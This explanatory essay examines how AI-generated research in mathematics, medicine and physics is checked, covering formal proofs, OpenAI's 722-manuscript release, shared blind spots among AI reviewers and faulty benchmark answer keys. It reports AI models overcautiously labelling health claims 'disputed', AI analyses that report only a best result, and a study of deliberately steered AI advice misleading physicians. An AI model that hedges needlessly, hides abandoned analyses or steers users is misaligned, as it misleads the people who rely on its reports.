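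They found mismatches in a far longer proof too. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down, and published a paper and a Lean version. At one point the paper claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. At another, the two reach different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that Lean has not confirmed the paper, not that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Mathematicians can therefore rely on the code to show that the theorem is true, but not to confirm a lemma they want to borrow from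 the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. People can still compare a particular paper with its code, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

Checking a formal proof does not test whether the result is novel. After OpenAI published ten formalized results in August 2026, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

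### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They covered 372 groups of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof. Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third, perhaps because it counted at the time of release or counted different things. By either count, more than half of the main results relied on ordinary proofs that nobody outside OpenAI had checked.

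Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts, and that the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to repair proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. The true share of faulty manuscripts is probably higher, because this count includes only faults found almost at once.

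Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits its own internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. This matters because an internal audit that finds serious errors one day after publication could have found them before.

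Mathematicians' first reactions varied. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University found some of the writing so bad that he would probably have deleted it if a stranger had emailed it to him. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics. None of the three had checked more than a small part of the release.

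Some of the results were still in doubt weeks later. One of the proofs simplified the research of Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, but in late November Kim still did not know whether anyone understood the proof, according to a summary of a *Financial Times* report in Vedomosti (2026). 72news.ru (2026) reported that the proof, of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, had not yet passed verification.

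Asking another AI system to check a result is quicker but settles little. In an article republished by Superinteressante, a mathematician at Monash University recounts asking OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results and being told that the result was a serious hallucination. Zubeldia and colleagues found that AI reviewers' objections to mathematics are often false, so a specialist would have to examine this objection too.

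Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. These failures affect how far the unformalized results should be trusted. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If it really solved 350 of them and wrote a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the other 3,650, about 37 results would be wrong, nearly one in ten of those that looked solved. At 5%, about a third would be wrong. The same arithmetic produces many false positives in a field where few hypotheses are true. A formal proof is the only check on the list that removes the problem completely.

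### Rerunning analyses and repeating experiments

Outside mathematics, the closest equivalent to running Lean is rerunning an analysis. AI agents can do this for many papers at once. In the tests described earlier, AI systems did well with social science data but often failed with machine learning experiments.

A failed rerun is hard to interpret because the agent may have made the mistake. Suppose that 12 of 100 papers have irreproducible numbers, about the share that SCORE found among papers with data and code. If an agent fails to reproduce 90% of the faulty papers and 20% of the sound ones, it will report about 28 failures, and about 18 of those will be sound papers. Testing the agent on papers that people have already reproduced would show how often it fails on sound work.

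AI-generated analyses should be easier to rerun than human ones, since an AI system can save every command it runs. The system should also save the analyses it abandoned. If it tests many effects that do not exist and reports only the best result, anyone who reruns the final code will get the same false positive.

The remedy is to collect new data, which AI can also speed up in some laboratories. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes a Yale University experiment on how differently shaped laser pulses affect a rubidium atom. Claude controls the pulses and collects the measurements, and can do in one night what would take a person a week. The physicist Logan Wright wants to design more experiments in which machines control every input and output, so that an AI can run them.

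Most research does not fit this pattern. If the walkers in the sleep trial have to walk every evening for a month, a replication would take at least a month, even if an AI system could plan it and analyse the data within a day. Recruiting 300 participants might take longer. If an AI system proposed 1,000 findings of this kind in a week, most of them would go untested for years. Somebody would have to choose which to test, and if people tested only the ones they liked, nobody would learn how reliable the rest are.

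### Errors that every checker misses

Replication persuades people partly because different researchers make different mistakes. Two AI models trained on much the same text may make the same ones. Suppose that a share c of all errors escapes every checker, and that each checker independently finds a share d of the rest. The share of errors that all n checkers miss is then

c + (1 − c)(1 − d)ⁿ.

With c = 0.05 and d = 0.9, a single checker misses 14.5% of errors. The table compares this case with checkers that also miss 14.5% each but share no blind spots.

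| Number of checkers | All of them miss, if 5% of errors are shared | All of them miss, if none are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 5.0% | Practically none |

Adding more checkers of the same kind never brings the share of errors they all miss below 5%, and an editor gains almost nothing by adding another after the third. A weaker checker that misses different errors helps more. Suppose a human reviewer finds only 29% of errors, but is as likely to find the ones that all the models miss as any others. If she joins three models, the share of errors that everyone misses falls from 5.1% to 3.6%.

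Shared errors can be much more common than 5%. Naked Science, a Russian popular science site, describes a study from HSE University in St Petersburg, published in *Scientific Reports*. The researchers had ten models label 108 health claims as true, false or disputed, and compared the labels with those of medical specialists. The three strongest models agreed on 90 of the claims, and 31% of those shared labels were wrong.

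A majority vote of three models was right 67.6% of the time, about as often as one good model. All three agreed on 83% of the claims, so their errors could not have been independent. If each model had been right 67.6% of the time and erred independently, all three would have agreed on at most 34% of the claims, and at most a tenth of those shared verdicts would have been wrong.

The models mostly shared a tendency to be cautious, calling nearly 60% of the claims disputed, compared with 26% in the specialists' labels. One claim was that rosehip tea raises blood sugar. The specialists labelled it false, but the models called it disputed because someone might add sugar or honey. When the models chose "true" or "false", they were right 87% to 96% of the time. Some of the 31% may therefore reflect how readily the models called a claim disputed instead of false. A reader who took their agreement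 as proof would still have been misled, and a model that is too cautious about health claims might be too lenient about other kinds of claims.

Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers of scientific papers also repeat one another's points more than human reviewers do. To estimate c for AI reviewers, a journal could plant errors in manuscripts, have more and more models review them, and find the level at which the share of planted errors missed by every model stops falling.

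### Experts as the last check

Specialists can judge a whole study, including whether its question made sense and whether the evidence answers it. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on research questions from unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both resulting studies. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and researchers may be hard on a rival version of their own work. But the original authors had already worked on the same questions, an advantage most reviewers lack.

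People do much worse when they start from the AI's answer. In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians read written cases about critically ill neurological patients, each with advice from an AI system. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, the physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two physicians noticed the manipulation.

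Advice designed to mislead may be harder to detect than an honest mistake, and written cases leave out much of what a doctor learns at the bedside. The study has also not been peer reviewed. But the 47-percentage-point gap is so large that a hospital could not treat a physician's signature as an independent check. A similar trial could test a simple remedy by having half of the physicians write down their own decisions before they see the advice. Reviewers of AI-generated papers could likewise decide how they would have tested a claim before reading how the AI tested it.

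### Mistakes in the answer key

Tests of AI systems usually compare answers with a key, and the key can be wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists, mostly at Yale, to recheck answers to six widely used physics tests. According to The News International, the physicists reviewed 250 answers that had been marked wrong and found only 12 genuine physics errors.

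Some of the other answers were correct but written differently from the key. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key listed the equivalent √6P/18. In other cases the key was wrong, or the question left out an assumption needed to answer it. On one of the tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3% before the recheck and 87.5% afterwards.

The two scores are not directly comparable, because the original test had 70 questions and the corrected version kept 54. In rechecking four of the six tests, the physicists also examined only questions on which the graders had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. They could find correct answers that the graders had rejected, but not wrong answers that the graders had accepted, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high.

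Tests of AI reviewers need the same care. If the answer key lists only planted errors, an objection to a real mistake already in the paper counts as a false alarm. Specialists should examine the cases where the reviewer's findings differ from the key, and a random sample of those where they match, since both could be wrong.

### Standing measures

Most of these tests happened only once. A new model may replace one that passed within a month, so journals and AI companies would need continuous measures. Each of the four measures below has a precedent in science done by people.

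| Measure | Human precedent | Use with AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Plant errors regularly and count how many the checkers find | Airport scanners that insert images of weapons into pictures of luggage | Separate tests of AI reviewers, and the steered advice in the physician study |
| Audit a random sample of results | Random tax audits | Partial rechecks such as the one at Yale, mainly of answers marked wrong |
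| Pay people who find errors | The computer scientist Donald Knuth's cheques to readers who find mistakes in his books | Payments for reports of security flaws in AI systems |
| Publish corrections by model | Car recalls, which governments list by make and model | OpenAI's public history of corrections, without the model's name |

Planted errors test how well checkers work, but estimating how many of the results are wrong takes a random audit. OpenAI's release would suit one well. If 42% of the 372 main results have a formal proof, about 216 do not. Specialists could draw 50 of those at random and check each one fully. If five had serious errors, the estimated error rate would be 10%, with a margin of error from about 4% to 21%. That estimate is imprecise, but readers would learn far more from it than from the faults people happen to find in the manuscripts that interest them.

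Rewards for finding errors attract people the organizers would not have thought to ask, but they become expensive when errors are rare. Suppose a specialist needs 40 hours to check a manuscript, expects $100 an hour, and finds 80% of serious errors. If one manuscript in ten has such an error, the reward must be at least $50,000 to cover the specialist's time. If one in a hundred does, it must be at least $500,000. Paying the same reward for planted errors would give checkers a steadier income and show how many errors they miss. The ERROR project avoids the need for such large rewards by paying reviewers for their time as well as for the errors they find.

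A record of corrections is informative only if readers know how many results each model produced and how hard people looked for mistakes, since a model whose work nobody reads will have a clean record. OpenAI keeps the old versions of revised manuscripts public, which helps, but it has not disclosed the model's name or the prompts, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group OpenAI had consulted urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind a result.

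### Whether checking can keep up

Optimists can point out that AI makes checking faster as well as discovery. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Checkers certified the Riemann proof within a day, although its author had worked on it for about six weeks. Gomenyuk reports that the models in Rust's experiment took an average of 1.4 to 16.3 minutes to review a clinical trial, depending on the model. If checking always took a fifth as long as discovery, as it did for Navier–Stokes, it would keep up however fast discovery became.

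But specialists' time does not get cheaper in the same way. OpenAI estimates that an average result in its October release took the equivalent of three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro, or roughly 1,100 hours for 372 results. If a specialist needed 40 hours to read each of the 722 manuscripts, the total would be nearly 29,000 hours, or about a year's work for 16 people. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the computing for its ten August results cost roughly $2,000 in total, which would pay for 20 hours of a specialist's time at $100 an hour. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that, for ten earlier research-level problems, correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

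Producers of AI-generated results can leave less work for outside specialists by checking more before they publish. Mathematicians complained in September, when OpenAI announced that it had solved more than 100 problems but didn't say which, and again in October, when it released hundreds of manuscripts at once. Later that month it announced a result on the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists considered whether it was correct. Waiting for a formal proof would delay a result, but formalization now takes only hours or days in some cases, and the delay may do less harm than sending specialists a flawed manuscript.

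In mathematics, checking could plausibly keep up with AI-generated results that someone formalizes. It is less likely to keep up in medicine or the social sciences, where models can generate claims in minutes but no program can predict what 300 new participants will do.

### Trusting a proof that nobody understands

The mathematician James Maynard has noted that no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof, and Alpöge says that he does not understand all of it. There are still good reasons to believe the theorem. The statement is short, and specialists have checked it. Several independent programs accepted the proof, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can run them again. By contrast, a person must study the field for years before they can check a long human proof. Mathematicians also relied on the classification of finite simple groups for decades, although no single person had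 understood the whole proof.

With the Riemann proof, number theorists are in nearly the same position as the laypeople Hardwig described. They can inspect the statement and the record of the checking programs, but they have to take the 17 million lines in between on trust. They are trusting a few small programs that many people have examined and used on other proofs, which is easier to justify than trusting the model that wrote the proof.

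The objection is that mathematicians want more from a proof than to know that a theorem is true. Ana Caraiani, a professor at Imperial College London and Kim's supervisor, thinks it is important to know why an answer is right, and that the role of mathematics has always been to build structures and understand them. When people can follow a proof, they often learn a method for the next problem, and they can discover that they asked the wrong question. Marcus du Sautoy, a British mathematician, is more positive about AI. He says it helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that without it he would probably have died without knowing the answer.

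These positions are compatible, because a program can justify belief in a theorem and still leave people unable to build on it. The Clay Mathematics Institute will pay its $1 million prize for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis only after the proof has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. Its president, Martin Bridson, expects that understanding the proof will take time. Mathematicians are already trying to turn the code into shorter explanations that specialists can follow.

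The argument for trusting the Riemann proof does not apply to experiments. A mathematician can read the statement of the Riemann hypothesis without following its proof, but a physicist who doesn't understand an experiment may not know what its result means. Wright expects that an AI system will soon design an experiment that humans cannot understand. Others could repeat it and get the same result, but if nobody knew what the apparatus was measuring, they could not tell a discovery from a design fault present in both runs.
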